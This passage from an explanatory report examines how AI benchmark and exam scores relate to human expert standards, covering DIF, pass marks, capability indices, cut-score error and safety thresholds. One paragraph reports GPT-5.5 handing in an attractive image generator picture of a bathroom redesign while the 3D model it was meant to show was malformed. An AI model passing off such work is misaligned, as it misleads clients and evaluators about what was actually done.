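Kearns compared three statistical approaches to analysing OpenLLM Leaderboard scores on a set of tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. The psychologists' factor model leaves out the size of the AI model. An observational scaling law condenses the scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict results on other tasks, but leaves out measurement error. In Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model, size affects several capabilities, which then produce the scores with some error. This model fitted the data better than the factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling law.

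This suggests that much of what looked like general ability was an effect of size. It doesn't prove that models lack a general ability, since larger models may really be better at nearly everything. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability, so scores alone may not distinguish them. The study compared models with each other, so to find out whether a model with a chemist's exam score also has a chemist's laboratory skills, researchers have to test those skills directly.

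### Questions that work differently for people and models

Differential item functioning, or DIF, occurs when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Test makers routinely check for it, for example to make sure a mathematics question isn't harder for girls than for equally able boys. Researchers can use the same check to compare people with models.

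The Mantel-Haenszel method treats test takers with similar total scores as equally able. Suppose 60 chemists and 40 models took the chemistry test and got these results on one question:

| Total score | Chemists right | Chemists wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| 60–69 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

The method combines the score bands into a single odds ratio:

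α = Σ(AD/N)/Σ(BC/N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of chemists who were right and wrong, C and D are the same numbers for models, and N is the sum of all four. Here α is 2.88/8.88, or 0.32, so a chemist's odds of answering correctly are about a third of those of a model with a similar total score. Test makers usually convert α to −2.35 ln α, which is 2.6. ETS generally treats an absolute value of 1.5 or more as large.

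The organisers should then look for the reason. The question may have been in the models' training data, but DIF doesn't always mean that a question is faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation, depending on which groups they compared. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had deliberately included. Similarly, models might be better than chemists at naming reactions and worse at reading spectra. Both skills are part of chemistry, so removing those questions would make the test less complete.

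There is evidence that question difficulty differs between people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate how hard questions are for people from models' answers. The estimates often preserve much of the order from easy to hard, but this varies widely between subjects and tests. In one case, difficulties ranged from −2 to 2 and the estimates had a typical error of 1.90. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, rating every question as average would give an error of 1.15. Part of the 1.90 may come from models finding every question easier by the same amount, which wouldn't count as differential item functioning (DIF). On a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, for example, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

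DIF analysis can't always identify the faulty questions. If models have memorised half of the test, their totals are too high, so they seem to do unusually well on that half and unusually badly on the other. Testers can't tell from the statistics alone which half to distrust. The method also needs many test takers, and 20 models with similar training data are less varied than 20 chemists. To check a single model, testers could compare its results on questions written before and after its training ended, using people's results to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

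### Professional pass marks

The pass mark on a professional exam usually represents minimum competence, so passing does not by itself show expertise, even though the profession chose the cut score. A model that only just passes has matched the weakest candidate the profession would accept on that exam, and few people would call that candidate an expert.

The exam is also only one of several requirements for a licence. Most American states require new lawyers to have a law degree and pass a character check as well as the bar exam, and new doctors have to complete supervised training in hospitals. Examiners can leave out whatever the other requirements cover. A model that passes the exam hasn't met the other requirements, so GPT-4's bar exam result was evidence of legal knowledge but not of fitness to practise.

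A pass mark also applies only to the version of the test it was set for. Suppose every question on an official exam has a Rasch difficulty of 0 and the pass mark is 70%, while the questions on a practice exam are easier, with a difficulty of −0.5. Someone who would get 70% on the official exam would get 79% on the practice exam. A model that gets 75% on the practice exam seems to have passed, but would get only about 65% on the official exam.

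In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) tested ten models on sample exams for four certificates in privacy and AI governance. They bought the exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which awards the certificates. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and GPT-5 averaged 91.3%. Witherspoon and colleagues concluded that the best models match or exceed human-level performance.

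No people took the exams in this study, so the conclusion depends on the pass mark. Candidates need 300 points out of 500, but the association doesn't disclose how it converts correct answers into points. Witherspoon and colleagues relied on an estimate from the website Privacy Bootcamp that 85% correct is always enough. Elsewhere they put the pass mark at roughly 66–83%. The best models average above all of these figures, so they would probably pass if the official exams are about as hard as the samples.

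Some of the reported results conflict. Witherspoon and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on all four exams, but DeepSeek-R1 got 86.7% on American privacy law, and each of the other two got exactly 90% on at least one exam. On the exam for privacy technologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro's total is 83 out of 90, but its marks on the individual topics add up to only 68, or 76%. The reported total is a clear pass, but a score of 76% is in the range where the result is uncertain.

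Witherspoon and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.24 between models' scores on the technologist and manager exams, and suggest that managing privacy requires somewhat different knowledge. However, the correlation calculated from their published totals is 0.87, or 0.43 without the weakest model. In a sample of only ten, one weak model can make two abilities appear related.

*Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on 689 multiple-choice questions from the official study guides for four American certificates. GPT-4o averaged 82% and Claude 3.7 averaged 83%, above the 70% that the researchers call a typical human pass threshold. The study guides aren't public, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions. But the threshold wasn't set for this collection of questions. A human candidate has to pass a particular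 exam with its own pass mark, whereas the collection mixes a fundamentals exam with more advanced ones and takes 71% of its questions from a single certificate.

The averages also depend on the mix of questions. Both models got about 86% of the single-step questions right, but about 77% of the multi-step ones. In the study guide for the Certified Construction Manager exam, 46 of the 50 questions were multi-step, so the overall average probably overstates how well the models would do there.

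Construction managers need to read drawings, but only nine of the 689 questions referred to a figure. The models got about 40% of these right, or roughly four of the nine. With so few questions, their true success rate could plausibly be from 14% to 79%. This is a case of construct under-representation, because even a model that got all nine wrong could have scored 98.7% overall.

### Evidence from paid work

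A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty about extrapolation by giving a model real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project on average. People compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

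When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, or about 99 projects, nearly twice the score of the next-best model in its comparison. Better software around the models may explain part of the earlier rise to 15.8%. For example, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision.

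These results are better evidence of professional ability than an exam score, because clients paid for the projects. But judging the work takes care. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%.

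The results also support the view that models' abilities are organised differently from people's. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates didn't fall on projects that took people longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music. A human freelancer's success on a long, demanding project is usually good evidence that they can handle a short one in the same field.

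A high score on the index still wouldn't mean that a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the index and in GDPval are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to work out what needs doing and find the relevant information themselves. The research group Epoch AI tried to test more of these skills by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks, according to Hong and colleagues.

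That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the tasks well enough for Epoch to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a later test in which none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but unlike most benchmarks, the test uses a standard that the employer already applies to people.

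Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide some evidence for broader conclusions. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of models' performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Models mostly improved continuously across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If that pattern holds, progress on one sample of text tasks should be a reasonable guide to progress on others. It wouldn't be evidence about tasks that depend on drawings, sound or physical work. Models can also improve at every task while remaining much better at some than others.

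### Achievements as evidence

Some achievements show exceptional ability without any cut score. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently even for large tables, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

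Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year."

Specialists had failed to prove this for over four decades, so proving it would almost certainly exceed any expert-level cut score in this field. The usual threats to validity hardly apply, because the models can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and there were no answer options to give them clues.

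Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics, which is evidence that they can make discoveries. It also reports that they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means translating a known proof into a form that a computer can check, which is very demanding but doesn't require finding the proof.

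An achievement shows that a system can do something, but not how often it succeeds. If a system attempted 200 open problems and solved one, its success rate would be 0.5%, and the public might hear only about the success. People also judge mathematicians by their best theorems, but they can reasonably assume that someone who proved a famous conjecture could review a colleague's paper or supervise a doctoral student. With a model, each of these abilities needs separate evidence. In the same month that Anthropic announced Fable 5.2's results in physics, Hong found that the model fell short of the standard for an employee at Epoch.

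Success in mathematics is most likely to carry over to other problems where a computer can check the answers. A system can then make many attempts and discard the failures before anyone relies on them. Chemists usually can't check a new synthesis proposed by a model with a computer, and may need days in the laboratory to find out whether it works.

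## Putting people and models on one scale

The panel's cut score of 69 can't be used to judge a model's score on another chemistry benchmark. A second panel could set a new cut score there, but benchmarks quickly become less useful as models' scores approach 100%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*) to 94% by September 2026 (Benjamin Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). With a common scale, a panel could set a cut score once and apply it to each new benchmark.

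### Linking two tests

Psychometricians carry scores from one test to another by linking the tests, which must share either some questions or some test takers.

Exam boards often repeat a few of last year's questions to link the two years' scales. Suppose the repeated questions have an average Rasch difficulty of 0.2 on last year's scale and −0.4 on this year's. The questions haven't changed, so values on this year's scale must be 0.6 lower, and a cut score of 1.0 becomes 0.4. If this year's candidates had seen the repeated questions in advance, those questions would look too easy and the new cut score would be too low. Models may have seen published questions in training, which makes this kind of link risky for AI benchmarks.

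The alternative is to give both tests to the same test takers. Suppose an AI model scores 73% on the chemistry test and 27% on a harder one, and all the questions within each test are equally difficult. Under the Rasch model, the AI model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the first test and one unit below that of the second, so the second test is two units harder. The cut score of 69% on the first test corresponds to an ability 0.8 units above that test's difficulty. A test taker with that ability is 1.2 units below the second test's difficulty and would be expected to score 23% on it.

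This result holds only if people also find the second test two units harder. If chemists who take both tests find the second only one unit harder, a borderline chemist would score 45% on it. A cut score of 23% would then pass a model that scored 30%, well below the borderline chemist's 45%. Translating a human standard from one benchmark to another therefore requires results from people who have taken both, although models' results can show how to translate a model's score.

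### People as entries in a capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They used a version of the Rasch formula that treats each benchmark as a single question:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The 1,324 known scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

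The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index originally had no human baseline.

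In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the original scale as if they were models. The table shows each group's position on the scale and the human scores it is based on.

| Group | Capability | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Academic questions (MMLU) 34.5%, school science (ScienceQA) 88.4%, trivia (TriviaQA) 79.7% |
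| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, competition mathematics (MATH level 5) 40%, computer use (OSWorld) 72.4%, school arithmetic (GSM8K) 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, finance tasks (PRBench) 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH level 5 90%, geography from images (GeoBench) 90% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as the domain experts, and GPT-5 scored 2.81. On the lab's trend line, the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025.

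Each group's position depends on two to four scores, some of which are weak evidence. One of the GPQA figures for domain experts comes from the checkers whose answers decided which questions stayed in the test. The benchmark's builders estimated the MMLU figure from the 95th percentile of students' exam results. The committee's 79.6% on finance tasks is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not their score on the tasks. The top performers are the best player on GeoBench and one student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

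A position on the scale is especially uncertain when it is based on scores close to 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts a person 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 95% puts them 2.9 units above it. A few more correct answers from one gold medallist could therefore move the top tier by about as much as the best models gain in a year. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab calls the shortage of human data its most immediate problem, and asks for experts to take easy benchmarks and average people to take hard ones.

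### Why average people came out above experts

The table leaves out most tests that are easy for people but have been hard for models. The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks for this reason, including ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense). With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. TriviaQA appears both in the list of removed benchmarks and in the table of human scores, so the lowest tier may depend on only two scores.

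This happened because the difficulties come almost entirely from models' results, and the different groups of people took different tests. Suppose models score equally well on a puzzle test and a science test, so both tests have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Average people take only the puzzle test and score 90%, which gives them a capability of 4.2. Experts take only the science test and score 70%, which gives them a capability of 2.8, even though they would probably have done at least as well as average people on the puzzles.

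The lab tested this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores with assumed values. Wherever average people scored above 90% on a benchmark, it gave skilled generalists and experts 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people. Average people still ranked higher than seemed plausible, probably because they had no scores on hard benchmarks.

Removing the eight benchmarks restores the expected order but narrows what the scale measures. A model that scores 2.54 matches domain experts on the remaining benchmarks, which are mostly technical and scientific. The lab warns that this doesn't mean the model can replace experts at work. The choice of benchmarks also partly guarantees the result, because the lab kept those where difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI seemed reasonably aligned.

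### The October 2027 forecast

The lab extended its trend line and predicted that models would reach the top-performer level around October 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' position. The trend rises by about 0.8 units a year, so a one-unit change in that position would shift the date by more than a year.

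Later results suggest that the forecast was too cautious for mathematics. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists solved between them, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Models reached 94% within six months of the forecast. This doesn't prove that they have reached the top-performer level, because neither top performer took FrontierMath, but the proof that VP ≠ VNP is better evidence that they have.

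The forecast may have been too optimistic about other abilities. At the end of August 2026, the same lab published *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which replaces the single scale with four: scientific knowledge and reasoning, fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and older question-answering tests. The best models were above every human group in science but only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks. They were still behind experts on fluid intelligence, where the lab expected them to pass the top performers in mid-2028. The experts' lead may already have shrunk. The average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the main puzzle benchmarks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

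Using four scales makes the shortage of data worse. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every scale. Average people can no longer rank above experts, but only because this assumption rules it out. The assumption is reasonable for science but less obviously so for practical computer tasks, where a chemist may have no advantage. Even with the assumption, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

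The groups also changed between the two versions. The gold medallist moved from top performer to domain expert, and the MMLU estimate moved from domain expert to a new group of top high-school performers. On the science scale, every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups. The lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which measure broad recall more than the ability to do science. Specialists with doctorates scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests. A cut score based on these human groups would therefore be a poor way to define scientist-level performance.

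### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare tests that have no test takers in common. The method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and the amount of work required. Ratings run from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above.

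For example, a well-known psychological test asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally seeing. This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions using the written instructions, and checked a sample of its ratings against people's.

A model then takes the rated questions and gets an ability level on each dimension, roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its level on the second dimension is two below what the question demands. Predictions based on these levels were more accurate than those of other methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

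A panel could use the levels to write an expert standard that isn't tied to any one benchmark, such as level 5 in knowledge of the natural sciences and level 4 in logical reasoning. To apply the standard to a new benchmark, the organisers would rate its questions and use those that demand these levels. Earlier models' results wouldn't change when a new model came out, though they can on Epoch's index. None of the current questions is above level 5, so scores beyond that level are extrapolations.

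The knowledge levels follow the stages of education, with level 4 for undergraduate study and level 5 for graduate study or beyond. Like the "graduate-level" label on GPQA, these levels don't show how many graduates could answer a question.

### Calibrating the levels to everyone in the world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to give ADeLe's levels a human meaning by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. They define a question's level as:

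L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would answer correctly, and B is the base, the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

The base differed between dimensions. It was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, which measures the amount of work in a question. At level 2, about 4% of people would therefore succeed on a knowledge question, but only 0.1% on a volume question. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so people were estimated to do about as well on questions with high ratings as on those with low ones. The ratings on these two dimensions are therefore a poor guide to how hard a question is for people.

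Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used published results from school surveys and reasoning tests. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had taken it and the share who had answered correctly, and asked it to estimate the share for the whole world. The estimate had to account for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

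They checked the method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On the ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the five models were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unchanged results. On TIMSS, an international survey of pupils' mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with 0.83 for the subgroups' unchanged results, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of the questions less accurate.

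Even the good result on the ICAR is limited evidence for the world estimates. Each subgroup was part of the larger group the language models had to predict, and all its members had taken the test. Estimating how adults who never attended secondary school would do on a science test requires much more extrapolation, and there are no results to check the estimate against. Romero and colleagues warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and they found that errors grew with cultural distance. A mistaken estimate for an untested population would become part of the scale and affect every later comparison between people and models.

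Small errors also matter most at the top of the scale. If 0.1% of people can answer a question, overestimating that share by three percentage points gives 3.1%. With a base of 10, the question drops from level 3 to level 1.5. The same error on a question that half of all people can answer changes its level by less than 0.03.

Rare specialisms also complicate expert-level claims. Suppose one person in 2,000 is a chemist and only chemists can answer a question. The question is at level 3.3 if all of them get it right and at level 3.6 if only half do. Most of the level reflects how few chemists there are, and a question that is hard for chemists is only 0.3 higher than an easy one.

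### Order without equal steps

People naturally compare the gaps between scores on all these scales. Epoch AI calls its index linear, and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nothing justifies this. A higher score is usually evidence of a better model, but equal differences in score needn't be equal differences in capability.

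Exams have the same limitation. If one pupil gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that this pupil is 50% better. Schools mostly use exam scores to rank pupils or to decide who passes, and neither use depends on the size of the gaps between pupils.

According to Lewis, an item response model doesn't solve the problem because its formula determines the size of the steps. Under the S-shaped curve in Epoch's index, the step from 88% to 98% on a benchmark is nearly as large as the step from 50% to 88%. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the step from 88% to 98% would be about a quarter as large as the other. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, with the straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer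 either set of step sizes.

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, has real units but leads to odd conclusions if it is read as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, which would mean that a single update added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady progress by models would look exponential when measured in minutes.

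One commenter replied that temperature scales also rest on conventions, and that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts what they need to know. Lewis accepts that imperfect numbers can be useful and reports that replacing the index with a simple ranking of models gives similar overall results, with a correlation of about 0.97. The objection applies to claims about how much better a model is or whether progress is speeding up.

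This argument doesn't affect pass or fail decisions, because they depend only on order. Suppose the cut score is 2.54 and two models are at 2.3 and 2.8. If someone stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order, the first model still fails and the second still passes. Percentiles among people are unaffected for the same reason. The argument does undermine statements such as "twice as far above the expert level", as well as the October 2027 forecast, which assumes the trend will stay straight on one particular scale.

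Some ways of setting a cut score also depend on the scale having equal steps. Suppose three Bookmark judges choose abilities of 1, 2 and 6, and a model is at 3.5. The judges' mean is 3, so the model passes. Squaring every number keeps the order the same, but the mean becomes 13.7 and the model, now at 12.25, fails. The judges' median is below the model on both scales, so a panel that wants its decision to depend only on order should use the median.

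A ranking of people and models is reliable only if the scale measures a single dimension. Average people ranked above or below experts depending on which benchmarks the lab included, and rescaling the scores could not have corrected that. A cut score is therefore easier to defend on a scale for one field, where the people and models have answered similar questions.

Within such a field, organisers can also link two tests without assuming equal steps. Suppose the cut score on the old chemistry test is 69, and 30% of a large group of chemists score below it. If 30% of the same group score below 41 on a new test, the new cut score is 41. This method uses only the chemists' ranks, but locating the 30% point precisely requires a few hundred chemists, who must take both tests while the old one is still useful.

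## Errors around the cut score and what they cost

Suppose the chemistry panel's cut score stays at 69 and another model scores 73. It has passed by four questions, but it might have scored lower on different questions, and different judges might have set a higher cut score. Whether that margin is enough also depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants to advertise an expert-level model should demand more certainty than a laboratory deciding whether to add safeguards.

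### The chance that the model is above the cut

Treat the 100 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and suppose the model has a 73% chance of answering each correctly. The standard error of its score is then:

√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 4.4

The cut score has a standard error of about 2.4 because it comes from only five judges. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the score and the cut is:

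√(4.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 5.0

The model's lead of four questions is 0.8 times this combined error. On a normal curve, that corresponds to about a 79% chance that the model's average score over the whole pool of questions is higher than the average cut score of all the judges who might have served.

The 79% also holds only if we knew nothing about the model before the test. Suppose results from an earlier version had led us to expect a score of about 66, with a standard error of 5. Weighting this expectation and the test score by their precision gives an estimate of 69.9, and the chance that the model is above the cut drops to 59%. Prior information matters here for the same reason that the share of experts matters in a contrasting-groups study.

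The standard error of 2.4 may also be too small. If panels differed as much as the two in the Malaysian dental study, the cut score's standard error would be nearly 12 and the chance would be only 62%. None of these figures accounts for errors in the answer key or questions the model has memorised, which bias the score instead of adding random error.

### Runs, prompts and tools

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each of half the questions and a 51% chance on each of the others, which averages 73%. Ten runs would reduce the standard error of its score from 4.4 points to 2.5. If the average stayed at 73%, the chance that the model is above the cut would rise from 79% to 88%. Even unlimited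 runs would raise it only to 89%, because the test would still have the same 100 questions and five judges.

The model's score also depends on the prompt. If its average score varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined error rises to 5.9 and the chance falls to 75%. A developer who tries four such prompts and reports the best result will overstate the typical score by about 3 points, which is most of the model's lead.

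Results from different tool setups are easier to interpret when they are reported separately. If the model scores 73 with a chemical database and 61 without one, the average of 67 describes neither setup. An advertisement should give the result for the setup that customers will use.

A safety test should instead use the strongest setup an attacker could realistically obtain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from an industry body for AI developers, recommends simulating such attackers, including ones who can remove a model's safety restrictions. It also advises leaving some margin for better prompts and tools that people discover after release. Reporting only the best of four prompts exaggerates the ability customers will see, but it is good practice in a test of what an attacker could achieve.

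### Error near the cut and consistent classification

Under the 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Cizek and colleagues quote, testing programmes should report the standard error of measurement near each cut score. The error varies along the scale, so an average over all scores isn't enough. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error from sampling questions is about 3.3 percentage points for a score near 70% but only 1.5 for a score near 95%. A developer who sets the expert level at 70% therefore needs to report the larger figure, even if the newest model scores 95%.

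The *Standards* also ask for the percentage of test takers whom the programme would classify in the same way if it applied the procedure twice. For a single model, the equivalent is the chance that two tests would give the same verdict. Suppose the model's true score is exactly 73 and the cut score is fixed at 69. The model would pass about 84.5% of tests with 100 new questions, so the chance that two tests agree is:

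0.845² + 0.155² ≈ 0.74

About one in four pairs of tests would give conflicting pass/fail results. For a model with a true score of 69, half of the pairs would conflict, while a model with a true score of 85 would pass almost every time.

If a benchmark's operators report the average consistency for all the models they test, that figure could hide the cases that matter. When eight out of ten models are far from the cut score and the other two are right at it, the average is 90%, although the verdicts on those two are close to chance. A developer making a claim about one model should report the figure for that model, ideally after testing it on a second set of questions.

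### How sure is sure enough

Someone who treats the model as having reached the level makes a false positive if it hasn't. Someone who treats it as falling short makes a false negative if it has reached the level. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the level, and let C be the cost of each mistake compared with the right decision. Treating the level as reached has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false positive), and treating it as not reached has an expected cost of p × C(false negative). The first is lower when:

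p > C(false positive)/(C(false positive) + C(false negative))

If both mistakes are equally bad, the required probability is 50%. Suppose a company thinks that falsely advertising a model as expert-level is 19 times as bad as failing to advertise a real expert-level model. It should wait until the probability that the model is expert-level reaches 95%. If a laboratory thinks that missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, it should add them once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%.

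| Model's score | Chance it is above the cut | Advertise (95% needed) | Add safeguards (10% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | No | No |
| 64 | 18% | No | Yes |
| 69 | 50% | No | Yes |
| 73 | 79% | No | Yes |
| 80 | 99% | Yes | Yes |

A score of at least 77 justifies the advertisement, and a score of at least 63 justifies the safeguards. The model that scored 73 shouldn't appear in the advertisement, but it clearly needs the safeguards. A model that scored 64 needs them too, even though it failed the test by five questions. The company and the laboratory can use the same definition of expertise and the same panel and still act at different scores.

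Nobody knows exactly how harmful each error is, but the decision often doesn't depend on an exact figure. At 79%, adding safeguards is right unless unnecessary safeguards are nearly four times as bad as a missed danger. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument without numbers, saying that developers may choose to investigate too many models because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing.

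The rule is less helpful when one kind of mistake would be catastrophic. If missing a dangerous model were 10,000 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the required probability would be about 0.01%, and even a model that scored 50 would exceed it. A test with 100 questions and five judges can't distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. The laboratory would need other evidence, or it would need to add the safeguards to every model it couldn't rule out as dangerous.

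### Safety thresholds without a cut score

Several AI developers have safety policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. These thresholds are performance standards, but they often have no cut score. The Forum's example is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

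Anthropic's threshold of replacing rare expert talent in developing novel chemical and biological weapons is more specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these experts as a small number of world-leading specialists, "e.g., hundreds". This identifies a reference population, but not the score its members would get on any test.

The Forum says deciding what test result would be worrying is one of the hardest parts of these assessments. One solution it describes is to use human experts as a benchmark, especially those with PhD-level expertise in fields such as virology. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the risk is still low.

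Developers who do this should be careful about using the experts' average as the threshold. A model can score below the average and still outperform one of the experts, as with the five chemists, so a laboratory could overlook a dangerous model.

The Forum also describes ruling out a threat by showing that a model lacks just one of the necessary skills. This makes false negatives more likely. Suppose an attack requires two skills, the model has both, and each test independently has a 10% chance of missing the skill it measures. The chance that at least one test misses is 19%, and one miss is enough for the laboratory to conclude that the model is safe.

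### Reading a level from a success curve

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, published in 2025 by the AI security company Irregular, describes how to turn a model's test results into a number. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve falls to that rate.

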